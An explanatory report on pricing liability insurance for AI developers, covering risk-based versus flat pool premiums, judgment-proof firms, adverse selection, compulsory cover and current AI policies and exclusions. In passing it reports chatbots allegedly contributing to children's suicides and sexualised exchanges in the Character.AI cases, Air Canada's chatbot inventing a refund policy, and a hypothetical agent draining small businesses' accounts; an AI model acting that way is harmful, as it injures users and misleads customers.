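# Risk-based pricing and the riskiest developers in AI liability insurance pools

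## How liability insurance and pools share risk

Liability insurance pays when a policyholder owes damages to someone else. A company that builds or runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems can buy it from an ordinary insurer or join a pool, in which members or insurers share each other's losses through a common fund or agreed contributions. A pool can charge a flat premium, which is the same price, or the same rate per unit of activity, for every member. It can instead charge a risk-based premium, which depends on the expected losses of the individual member or of its risk class. A risk class is a group of policyholders who pay one rate because they share features such as industry or occupation. Risk-based premiums give members a financial reason to be careful, but they can also drive out the most dangerous members, whose victims are the most likely to need compensation.

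Suppose that ten AI developers form a pool and each wants $10 million of cover. Nine test their systems thoroughly, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing $10 million of harm. The tenth hardly tests at all, and its chance is 11%. The pool prices by risk, so it quotes each careful firm $180,000 a year and the careless firm almost $2 million. The careless firm, which owns $3 million in total, turns down the offer and keeps trading. A year later, its software agent empties the bank accounts of several hundred small businesses, which lose $10 million and can recover at most $3 million from the firm. A flat premium of $360,000 might have kept the firm in the pool, but the nine careful members would then have paid double their risk-based premium.

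The last part of that story resembles what happened to Character.AI, a company whose users chat with AI characters. It reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots contributed to the suicides of two children and exposed others to sexualised and bullying exchanges. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company had reached preliminary settlements with five families. It had neither completed nor paid them when it filed for bankruptcy, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German article that draws on Reuters.

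Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits and debt collection against the company, so people with claims have to wait alongside its other creditors. *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* (Archer, 2026) puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Two proposed sales would raise $44.7 million, but in early December they still needed a judge's approval, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026). Before the filing, the company's bankers approached 28 prospective parties and heard repeatedly that the litigation and regulatory trouble were obstacles to a deal, according to National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*. The case shows that a billion-dollar valuation doesn't guarantee that a company can pay people with claims against it, though the families may still collect from Google, which they also sued. None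 of this reporting shows that a high premium had kept Character.AI from buying insurance. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, much of it on computing power and staff.

### Who can owe damages for an AI system

When an AI model harms someone, several companies have usually had a part in building or using it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, distinguishes three kinds of company. A foundation model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a general-purpose model. A downstream developer, such as the legal software company Harvey, builds a product on top of it. A deployer, such as a bank or a hospital group, uses the product in its own work or services. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

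When a bank's AI agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the fault may lie in the model, in the way the downstream developer connected it to the payment system, or in the bank's failure to supervise the agent. The customer can try to sue the model's developer, the downstream developer or the bank. Air Canada, a deployer, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Fortune (2026) reported that the families in the Character.AI cases had sued the developer on grounds including negligence and wrongful death, and that the company and Google had agreed in principle to settle. The court filings contained no admission of liability.

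In insurance, a third party is anyone outside the contract between insurer and policyholder, including the policyholder's customers. Both customers and strangers can suffer losses that the average user does not. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that an AI legal advice service can be reliable overall while a few users bear the full cost of its occasional errors. Insurance moves that cost to the provider and its insurer, and spreads it across all users through the price of the service.

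Liability insurance does not cover every harm. General liability policies cover accidents, which may exclude harm from a product's intended design. In thousands of lawsuits, users blamed the social media company Meta's platforms for addiction. The Delaware Superior Court held that harm from deliberate design choices was not an accident, so Meta's insurers did not have to fund its defence, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026). An AI developer that designs a chatbot to hold users' attention could face the same argument.

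### How insurers build a premium

A premium has to cover the losses, claim-handling costs and other expenses that the insurer expects from a policy, plus its target profit. Werner and Modlin (2016) call this the fundamental insurance equation in *Basic Ratemaking*, a standard textbook for actuaries, and the Casualty Actuarial Society (2014) teaches the same formula. Trout and colleagues calculate the expected losses by multiplying the cost of an incident by the number of incidents per unit of use and by the amount of use.

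Two other parts of the price, the contingency provision and the cost of capital, matter a great deal for AI. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 30* (2025), a draft rule for American actuaries, calls for a contingency provision wherever the rest of the price does not already allow for error in the insurer's model or estimates. The insurer does not expect to keep this margin for uncertainty as profit. The cost of capital arises because an insurer needs money in reserve for bad years, and whoever supplies that money wants the return they could get elsewhere at the same risk.

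premium = expected loss + expenses + margin for uncertainty + cost of capital

Nine of the pool's ten members each have an expected loss of $100,000 a year (a 1% chance of a $10 million accident), and the tenth has an expected loss of $1.1 million, so the pool's losses average $2 million a year. Most years cost nothing, and a bad year costs $10 million or more. If the pool could pay for only one accident, it would run short about once in 80 years. If it could pay for two, it would run short about once in 2,200 years. Solvency rules typically require an insurer to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, so this pool needs $20 million, made up of $2 million from premiums and $18 million of capital. If investors want a 9% return on that capital and it earns 4% in safe bonds, members must pay the other 5%, which is $900,000 a year. With another $400,000 for expenses and $300,000 for the chance that the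 estimates are wrong, the pool has to collect $3.6 million a year. The simplest way to charge members according to risk is to split that total in proportion to their expected losses.

| Part of the yearly premium | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Expenses | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Margin for uncertainty | $15,000 | $165,000 |
| Cost of capital | $45,000 | $495,000 |
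| Total | $180,000 | $1,980,000 |

Dividing the $3.6 million equally gives a flat premium of $360,000. At that price the careful members pay $900,000 of the careless firm's $1.1 million expected loss, which economists call a cross-subsidy.

Ten firms that each set aside enough for their own accident would tie up $100 million, but if they pool their reserves they need only $20 million. This saving depends on their accidents being independent. Trout and colleagues report that three foundation model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could cause losses for many policyholders at once. If all ten members had built on the same faulty model, the pool could face $100 million in claims in a single week.

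The $300,000 margin is the least certain number in the example, because AI incident data is still scarce and the systems change so fast that tables of past losses go out of date. Trout and colleagues would have insurers rely more on tests of the particular system. The usual alternative is experience rating, which adjusts a policyholder's premium to its own past claims, as when a motorist earns a discount for years without a crash. This works well for frequent, small losses but adjusts premiums too slowly when losses are rare and large. The careless developer, with its 11% yearly risk, has a 56% chance of going five years without a claim.

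### The forms a pool can take

Pools differ in who owns them, whom they must accept and who pays when the money runs out.

| Form | Whom it covers | Who makes up a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual | Its policyholders, who own it | Members, sometimes through extra contributions after a loss |
| Group captive | The companies that set it up and own it | The owners, who supplied the capital |
| Risk retention group | Members in similar lines of business, for liability only | Members |
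| Joint underwriting association | Applicants whom the ordinary market will not cover | Insurers in the state, policyholders or both, through levies |
| Reinsurance pool | Insurers, which pass on part of the risks they have sold | The participating insurers, in agreed shares |

The line between mutuals and group captives is loose, and Trout and colleagues describe the mutual they favour for frontier developers as a kind of group captive. A pure captive, by contrast, insures only its own parent group, so the risk stays within that group unless the captive buys reinsurance.

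In the United States, Congress lets risk retention groups sell liability cover nationwide on a licence from one state, but state guaranty funds, which pay claims when an insurer fails, do not cover them. Anyone harmed by a member therefore depends on the group's own money for compensation. Members of mutuals may owe retrospective premiums, which fall due only after a loss. This lets the mutual hold less capital in years with few losses, provided that members can still pay when losses are heavy.

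For a careless developer, the important difference between these arrangements is whether they can refuse to insure it. Mutuals, group captives and risk retention groups can generally reject an applicant or quote a price high enough to keep it out. A joint underwriting association, which insurers run together under state authority, exists to cover applicants that other insurers have refused. This is called a residual market, and its prices and deficits usually depend on politics as well as actuarial calculations.

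### How a loss passes through the layers

A pool rarely bears all of a large loss itself. It usually buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers and pools, mostly for losses above a set amount. A claim then passes from the developer to the pool, then to the pool's reinsurers and, where a state has promised to help, to the government. The figures below are invented and assume a policy with a limit of $200 million. The limit is the most the policy will pay, and here it includes the developer's own share.

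| Part of the loss | Who bears it | Loss of $30 million | Loss of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | The developer (its deductible) | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 million to $50 million | The pool | $29 million | $49 million |
| $50 million to $200 million | Reinsurers, which reimburse the pool | none | $150 million |
| $200 million to $1 billion | The government | none | $300 million |
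| Above $1 billion | The developer, while its assets last, and then the victims | none | none |

Take out the government's row and the $500 million loss leaves $300 million for the developer to find.

Policies often have one limit for the whole year and a lower one for each claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a technology company with a $5 million limit per claim. A data breach affects 100,000 of its customers, and they bring 50 lawsuits. The insurer owes $5 million in total because the lawsuits all stem from a single error. AI products that repeat one mistake across many customers fit this pattern.

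Capacity, the total amount of cover that insurers are willing to sell for a risk, limits even the best-funded tower. Trout puts the most that any one company can assemble at about $20 billion. The government backstop is a public promise to pay or reinsure losses above what private insurance covers.

### Why members leave, relax or never join

Adverse selection is the tendency of worse risks to buy cover and better risks to leave when the price does not reflect the difference between them. Dental insurance at one price for all appeals most to people who already know they need a crown. In the ten-member pool, a careful developer paying the flat $360,000 can see that an insurer able to identify it as careful would charge $180,000. If five careful members leave, the flat premium for the remaining five rises to $540,000, even if expenses and capital stay in the same proportion as before, which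 gives the remaining careful members more reason to leave.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else bears the loss. People who have bought full damage cover on a rental car, for example, park it in tighter spaces. The temptation grows with the coverage limit. According to Trout, insurers counter it by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, setting premiums by individual risk, inspecting policyholders, requiring safety practices and refusing claims from those who break the terms. Risk-based pricing therefore helps keep low-risk members in the pool and also gives developers a financial reason to test their systems, which a flat premium does not.

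A person or company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it could be held liable for. For example, a cyclist injured by an uninsured driver with no savings can win in court and still collect nothing. Large companies can also be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. Trout asked which AI developers could survive a sudden $20 billion bill and concluded, based on mid-2025 figures, that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while many of the start-ups plausibly could not.

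A judgment-proof developer cannot pay for all the harm it may cause, so it has too little reason to be careful. It also has too little reason to insure, because much of the policy's payout would cover damages the developer could not have paid itself. The careless firm in the ten-member pool would spend almost $2 million a year to protect $3 million of assets. Trout concludes that such firms will buy cover for these liabilities only if the law requires it.

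## How risk-based premiums can leave the riskiest developer uninsured

Suppose three AI developers could each cause a $10 billion loss. The chance is 0.1% a year for the safest firm, 0.5% for the middle firm and 2% for the riskiest. A fair premium, which just covers the expected loss, would cost them $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. A flat premium would cost each of them about $87 million. Most buyers will pay something extra to be rid of a risk, so this example assumes each firm will pay up to 1.5 times the loss it expects to bear. It leaves out expenses and the cost of capital for now.

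| | Safest firm | Middle firm | Riskiest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $10 billion loss | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Fair premium | $10m | $50m | $200m |
| Most it will pay if it can meet the whole loss | $15m | $75m | $300m |
| Most it will pay if it owns only $1 billion | $1.5m | $7.5m | $30m |

If all three firms can pay their damages and none has to join, the flat pool fails at once because the safest and middle firms refuse to pay the $87 million premium. The riskiest firm would pay it, but once it is alone in the pool, its premium rises to $200 million. Under risk-based prices, each firm's premium is below the most it will pay, and all three buy cover.

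### When the riskiest firm cannot pay

Now give the riskiest firm only $1 billion in assets. A $10 billion judgment would bankrupt it, but its owners would lose only the $1 billion. They expect to bear 2% of that, or $20 million a year, and will pay at most $30 million for insurance. The fair premium is still $200 million, because the insurer would have to pay the whole loss. The firm turns it down. In general, a firm buys full cover only if

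premium ≤ p × min(L, A) + r

where p is the yearly chance of the loss, L is its size, A is the firm's assets, min(L, A) is the smaller of the two, and r is the extra that the firm will pay to avoid risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses p × min(L, A) for the expected liability of anyone who might cause harm.

Shavell (1986) made the underlying argument in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showing that a firm indifferent to risk never buys liability cover if its assets are less than the possible loss. A firm that dislikes risk buys no cover if its assets are below a critical level. Above that level, it buys full cover if the insurer can observe its precautions. In the example, the critical level is about $6.7 billion, the value of assets (A) at which 1.5 × 2% × A reaches $200 million. If the riskiest firm has $1 billion in assets, nine-tenths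 of its premium would pay for damages it could not pay itself.

A smaller policy doesn't help the owners either. If the firm buys $1 billion of cover and faces a $10 billion judgment, it uses up the policy and still loses everything else it has. Shavell notes that partial cover can make sense when losses vary in size. The same firm might sensibly insure itself against a $500 million claim, so a developer can hold a liability policy and still have no useful cover for its worst accidents.

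A voluntary flat premium wouldn't bring the firm back, because at $87 million it is almost three times what the firm will pay. None of the three developers would join. The gap was smaller for the careless firm in the ten-member pool, which expected to bear $330,000 a year and faced a flat premium of $360,000. In this case, somebody would have to contribute $170 million a year before the riskiest firm would accept full cover.

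The same arithmetic shows that the firm has little reason to be careful. Suppose that an $18 million testing programme would halve its chance of an accident. This would cut the public's expected losses by $100 million a year but the firm's own by only $10 million, so the firm would not buy the programme. This assumes strict liability, under which the firm owes damages however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing. If the programme meets that standard, it removes the firm's entire $20 million expected liability, and the firm will buy it. Shavell (1986) concluded that judgment-proof firms take too little care under both rules, but that the problem is smaller under negligence.

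A smaller effect works in the other direction. If a firm goes bankrupt after an accident, victims can't collect the money it spent on testing, so they bear part of the cost of care. Trout attributes this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and follows Shavell in giving it little weight when disasters are rare. If the riskiest firm has a 2% chance of bankruptcy, a dollar of testing costs its owners about 98 cents.

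The assets a company stands to lose also depend on its corporate structure. If the middle firm moves its most dangerous model into a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, and courts can't reach the parent's assets, the most it will pay for cover falls from $75 million to $7.5 million. Holding parent companies liable reverses this drop.

Even a rich developer may refuse a fair price if it misjudges its own risk. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful AI developers are likely to be those that underestimate the danger most. If the riskiest firm puts its own risk at 0.5%, it will pay no more than $75 million, whatever its assets.

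### What changes when cover is compulsory

A law could require all three developers to carry $10 billion of cover. Prices would then determine who pays for the losses, but not who joins the pool.

| Compulsory cover | Safest firm | Middle firm | Riskiest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based premium | $10m | $50m | $200m |
| Flat premium | $86.7m | $86.7m | $86.7m |
| Cross-subsidy under the flat premium | pays $76.7m | pays $36.7m | receives $113.3m |

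Risk-based prices involve no cross-subsidy. They also give the riskiest firm more reason to invest in testing, because halving its chance of an accident cuts its premium by $100 million. Under the flat premium it saves about $33 million, because the pool's three members share the benefit equally. That is still more than the $10 million it would save without insurance. In a pool of 30 developers, however, the flat premium would save it only $3.3 million, less than the $18 million cost of the testing programme.

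The choice of price also affects which firms stay in business. Suppose the riskiest developer's business is worth $120 million a year before any liability costs. It closes if it has to pay $200 million, which is the right result because its expected harm exceeds its worth. At the flat price, it stays open and makes $33 million a year. The flat price could also close the safest firm if its business were worth $60 million, even though its expected harm is only $10 million.

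All this assumes that insurers can see how careful each developer is. If they can't, insurance creates moral hazard, and Shavell (1986) finds that a firm with full cover takes no care. Partial cover also weakens the incentive to take care. If the law required $5 billion of cover, the riskiest firm would pay $100 million for it, which would leave the firm with $900 million to lose in an accident instead of $1 billion.

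For this reason Shavell compares compulsory insurance with a rule that firms must own a minimum amount of assets. When insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement. When they can't, either may be better. An asset requirement keeps the firm's own money at risk, but a $10 billion minimum would shut out the riskiest firm even if its business were worth $500 million a year and it could easily afford the $200 million premium.

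Shavell makes an exception for companies whose accidents harm only their own customers. Customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product, so the company already has a reason to make it safer, and a financial requirement tends to do more harm than good. A bank choosing an AI agent may be able to judge its risk, but a hospital that suffers a cyberattack by somebody else's agent has no chance to do so. Trout (2025) cites some evidence that requirements help when accidents harm people other than the company's customers, from Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies and environmental damage.

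### When insurers cannot tell developers apart

Risk-based pricing requires an insurer that can tell riskier developers from safer ones. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when only one side of a sale has this kind of knowledge. The owner of a used car knows its quality, but buyers see only the market price. Suppose that cars range evenly from worthless to excellent, and that buyers value any car at 1.5 times what it is worth to its owner. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. The same is true at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

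Akerlof thought this explained why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. As the price rises, the people who still want cover are increasingly those who expect to need it. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. He saw this as a major argument for public cover, because even if every old person were willing to pay their own expected costs, there might be no private insurer that could afford to sell to them.

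The same process can occur among developers. Suppose there are many, all rich enough to pay for their losses, with yearly chances spread evenly between zero and 2%. A flat premium for everyone would be $100 million, but firms with chances below 0.67% won't pay that. Once they leave, the premium has to rise to $133 million, and more firms leave. It settles at $150 million, with the riskier half still insured. The market survives because no firm's chance exceeds 2% and the riskiest firms will pay well above their own expected losses. If every developer had only $1 billion in assets, however, no premium would sustain the market, because each policy would cost the insurer at least $100 million a year on average and no developer would pay more than $30 million.

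Insurers can also vary how much cover they sell. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed that competition over the amount of cover breaks up flat-price pools. Suppose a pool has 20 developers that can all pay their damages. Nineteen have a 0.5% chance of the $10 billion loss and one has a 2% chance, but insurers don't know which. The flat premium is $57.5 million. A rival insurer then offers $9.5 billion of cover for $50 million. The safer firms switch because they save $7.5 million each and value the missing $500 million of cover at only $3.75 million, while the risky firm values it at $15 million and stays. The rival makes a profit, and the old pool is left with one member that pays $57.5 million and has expected claims of $200 million.

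Insurers could try selling two policies: full cover for $200 million, and limited cover at the safer firms' rate of $5 million per $1 billion. To keep the risky firm from choosing the limited policy, insurers in this example have to cap it at $4 billion, which leaves the safer firms with cover for less than half the loss. The risky firm gets full cover at its own fair price and gains nothing from the presence of the safer firms.

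Even this arrangement fails when risky firms are rare, which in this example means one developer in ten or fewer. If one in 20 is risky, an insurer could offer everybody full cover for $60 million, attract all 20 developers and make a profit, until a rival drew the safer ones away again. Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded that such a market may have no equilibrium, meaning no set of policies that would last under competition. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later revised the model so that insurers and customers choose what information to disclose. They find that an equilibrium then always exists, in which everyone buys some cover at a common price and high-risk customers top it up to full cover at a price that reflects their higher risk.

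The high-risk buyer has full cover in both versions. Hidden information alone mostly takes cover away from safer developers. The riskiest developer declines insurance because it lacks assets.

### How much selection happens in practice

These models assume that customers know their risks better than insurers do. Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, argued that they often don't, and that courts and policymakers had exaggerated the threat of adverse selection. In one survey, 46% of American drivers placed themselves among the safest 20%. Siegelman also cited a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgement with simple statistical formulas. The formulas clearly did better in 47% of the studies and the experts in 6%, even though the experts often had more information. People are also slow to act on what they know. Life insurance buyers, for example, respond only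 weakly to changes in price or in their own risk.

By contrast, Siegelman's essay reports a study by Alma Cohen in which car owners who chose a low deductible cost their insurer about 20% more in claims. Cohen and Siegelman (2010) reviewed the research in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* and found that the link between risk and cover varies between markets and even between pools of policies.

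Siegelman's argument is probably weaker for frontier AI than for cars. A car insurer can build its formula from millions of past accidents, but nobody has a record of $10 billion AI losses. Developers also know their own test results and what they plan to release next. Private unemployment cover shows why this foresight matters. Siegelman's *Risky Business* (2024) reviews a book of the same name that describes SafetyNet, a policy that paid up to $9,000 to people who lost their jobs. It had a six-month waiting period to stop workers from signing up just before a layoff, but many could probably see trouble coming earlier, and the product failed. A developer could likewise buy cover before a risky launch.

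Sometimes people with lower risk buy more insurance, which economists call advantageous selection. One explanation is that cautious people both avoid accidents and are willing to pay for insurance. Siegelman (2024) describes a study of Medigap, private insurance that supplements the American public scheme for older people, in which policyholders spent less on medical care than people without it. However, the study attributed this largely to cognitive ability and found that attitudes to risk were not a main cause.

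If the two safer developers were cautious enough, all three could in principle stay in the pool at a flat premium. The middle firm would have to be willing to pay about 1.7 times its expected loss, which is plausible. The safest would have to be willing to pay 8.7 times its expected loss, which is a lot to expect even of a cautious firm. Advantageous selection is more likely to sustain a flat premium when members' risks are fairly similar.

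### Priced out, refused, expelled or self-insured

A developer can end up without outside cover in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

A firm is priced out when an insurer quotes a premium and the firm won't or can't pay it. The riskiest developer with $1 billion is in this position. Better information won't help, because the $200 million premium is already accurate. The firm will buy insurance only if the law requires it to or if someone else pays part of the premium.

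An insurer may instead refuse to quote. Siegelman (2024) points out that this is odd, since an insurer that knew the risk could charge more for it. Refusing makes sense if the insurer fears that only applicants with something to hide would accept the higher price. A developer that has been refused might get a quote by opening its systems to inspection, although the price may still be more than it will pay.

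A pool may expel a member by cancelling or declining to renew its membership after a large claim or a breach of the pool's safety rules. The threat of expulsion gives members a reason to behave, but expelling a firm ends the pool's influence over it just when its risk looks worst. Expulsion can also hurt people who were relying on the old policy, because many liability policies pay only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force. If a developer releases a model in March and is expelled in June, it may have no cover for a later lawsuit over that model.

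Finally, a company may choose to carry its own risk. A developer with $500 billion in assets can pay a $10 billion judgment itself, so its victims still receive their money, and it has little reason to pay for an insurer's expenses and profit as well. A developer with $1 billion can't pay that judgment in full, even if it says it self-insures. Putting the $1 billion into a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner, doesn't change that, and Trout (2025) would bar pure captives from satisfying an insurance requirement.

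Excluding the riskiest developer protects the public if insurance is a condition of operating, because a firm that can't get cover has to stop, and its expected harm stops with it. If insurance is optional, the firm carries on and still causes expected losses of $200 million a year, of which its owners bear $20 million and its victims $180 million. None of these losses would appear in the pool's accounts, and the premiums of the two insured firms would still be perfectly accurate.

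Compulsory insurance can also exclude firms that ought to operate. Shavell gives the example of someone whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks, but who can't afford the premium. Companies can often borrow against future profits, so this is less of a problem for them than for individuals. But a start-up whose product will earn $500 million a year from 2029 could still struggle to raise $200 million now.

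Where uninsured firms keep operating, a state fund can compensate their victims. Shavell describes such funds for people injured in car accidents by drivers who couldn't pay. In NewJersey, car insurers contributed to the fund. A similar fund for AI would need $180 million a year to cover the riskiest developer's victims. Splitting that equally between the other two firms would add $90 million to each of their premiums. The safest firm would then pay $100 million in total, compared with $87 million under a compulsory flat premium, because the riskiest firm would contribute nothing until it caused an accident.

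### Why splitting a small pool is expensive

A pool that wants accurate prices may be tempted to put its members into separate groups, each with its own fund. The cost of doing this depends on the number of members. Suppose that n developers each have a chance p of causing one equal-sized loss, and that their accidents are independent. The pool expects np claims a year. The standard deviation, a common measure of how far a year strays from the average, is the square root of np(1−p). Dividing the second figure by the first gives

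relative spread = √((1−p) / (np))

When p is 1%, the relative spread (the standard deviation of claims divided by expected claims) is about 4.5 for a pool of 5 members and 0.45 for a pool of 500.

This becomes expensive once we include the cost of capital. If each member has a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, the fair premium is $100 million. To survive all but the worst year in 200, the five-member pool needs enough money to cover one loss, or $2 billion per member. The 500-member pool needs enough to cover 12 losses, but that is only $240 million per member. At the same 5% cost of capital as in the ten-member pool, each member pays about $195 million in the small pool and $107 million in the large one.

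A pool can avoid most of this cost by charging different rates but keeping all the money in a single fund. It would still have little claims data for setting those rates, because five developers that each have a 1% chance of a claim per year would produce only one claim every 20 years on average.

The three developers in the main example couldn't run a pool by themselves. They would need $10 billion on hand, but their fair premiums bring in only $260 million a year. Holding the rest would cost about $487 million a year, more than the $390 million they would pay between them even if all three were rich. Excluding the riskiest firm wouldn't reduce this cost, because the other two still have a 0.6% chance of a loss each year and would need the same $10 billion, with one fewer member to pay for it. Such a pool would have to pass most of its risk to reinsurers, which can combine it with unrelated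 losses, such as those from hurricanes and earthquakes.

The calculation changes again if one fault can cause accidents at many companies. If every pair of members has the same correlation ρ, from 0 for independent losses to 1 for losses that always occur together, the relative spread is multiplied by √(1 + (n−1)ρ). With ρ at just 0.1, a pool of 500 developers has a relative spread of about 3.2, roughly the same as a pool of ten independent developers. Splitting the pool then increases the relative spread by less than it would if losses were independent, because pooling had reduced it by less.

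Rothschild and Stiglitz limited their model to risks that insurers can spread, which excluded nuclear war, floods and plagues. A large enough pool can absorb some correlation between claims. Neighbours catch the same illnesses, but a health insurer with customers in many distant towns can still rely on averages. AI systems built on the same few models can fail together wherever they are, so the money to pay claims in a bad year has to come from reinsurers, investors or governments whose other risks don't depend on those models.

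## What AI developers can buy in 2026 and how insurers rate them

An AI developer can buy the same liability policies as other technology companies, and a few insurers also sell policies written for AI. The ordinary policies rarely mention AI, so the developer and insurer may disagree after an accident about whether it is covered. The best-known AI policies cover at most about $50 million, and the $10 billion loss in the three-developer example is 200 times that.

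### Ordinary policies and silent cover

A developer typically holds several ordinary policies. General liability insurance covers physical injury, property damage and a few other harms, such as defamation. Errors and omissions insurance covers financial losses that customers suffer from a faulty service. The technology version of this policy suits companies that supply AI tools, not those that use them, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Cyber insurance covers hacks and data breaches, and directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against a company's leaders.

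Insurers wrote most of this wording before AI was common, so it neither promises nor excludes cover for AI. The industry calls this silent cover. Aon, an insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall into this category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) gives the same figure from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and adds that some in the industry dismiss such warnings as marketing. The two estimates may not be independent, because three Aon employees helped write AIUC's plan for the market (Trout and colleagues).

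Silent cover works like a flat premium for AI risk. Two software companies with the same revenue may pay the same for errors and omissions cover, even if one tests its AI agents for months and the other doesn't test them at all. The careless company stays insured, and the people it harms may be able to collect from its insurer.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, which started small and became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Cyber insurance is a less reassuring precedent for very large losses. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that many cyber insurers exclude some catastrophic events, such as state-sponsored attacks, and strictly limit how much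 cover they sell.

Ordinary policies can also leave a gap in cover when one AI company buys another. The target usually gets an extension of its old policy for past conduct, and the buyer takes out a new policy for future conduct. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice both before and after the sale, each policy may exclude the resulting claim because some of the conduct falls in the other policy's period. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) quotes David Halbreich, a lawyer for policyholders, who says AI companies' most common misconception about their cover concerns this gap.

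### The exclusions that insurers have filed

Some insurers are now excluding AI from policies that previously didn't mention it. In July 2025 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them.

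| Verisk form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Physical injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Physical injury and property damage, under the section for products and completed work |

The words "arising out of" can make an exclusion very broad. If a builder uses AI only for a single cost estimate, and that estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, which removes cover for the use or development of AI. An errors and omissions policy with that clause would cover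 little of an AI developer's work.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, but that figure is probably too high for general liability alone. It probably comes from a review by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, that also covered umbrella, small-business and errors and omissions policies. Rosanes describes the review as finding 4,078 state-level records, of which 2,369 were in force by the end of July. An insurer that files one form in 30 states can produce 30 records, so 2,369 isn't a count of insurers.

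An insurer that files an exclusion can choose whether to use it. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big “I”, an American association of insurance agents, calls such forms a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Verisk's head of liability told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms. He argued that without exclusions, some underwriters would refuse to insure a customer at all.

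Brokers are resisting AI exclusions. Hindustan Times reports that Marsh, the world's largest broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. But National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to more kinds of policy.

A blanket exclusion removes cover from careful and careless companies alike, but analysts cited by Big “I” expect some future exclusions to restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an outsider can audit. A developer that refused inspection would then lose cover that its more open competitors kept.

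### What AI-specific policies offer

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a $50 million policy from AIUC and a $25 million policy from Armilla.

These products differ in what they insure. Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, backs a developer's guarantee to its customers that its model will perform to a stated standard. If a scan-reading model's accuracy fell below that standard, the hospital that bought it could collect, but a patient whose tumour it missed couldn't, because the developer made the guarantee to the hospital. AIUC and Armilla sell liability policies, which are closer to what that patient would need.

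Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats, from invented facts to hijacked agents, with 26 insurance products, ordinary policies and exclusions. Three people independently used public material to judge each of the 1,430 combinations. In 969 combinations, insurers took no public position or the product was irrelevant. Of the other 461, insurers claimed to cover the threat in 243, excluded it in 91 and left coverage unclear in 127.

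| Product | Threats it claims to cover, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| AIUC liability policy | 44 |
| Coalition's AI addition to cyber insurance | 41 |
| Armilla liability policy | 30 |
| Testudo liability policy | 22 |
| Apollo's policy for autonomous systems | 16 |
| Munich Re's aiSure | 12 |

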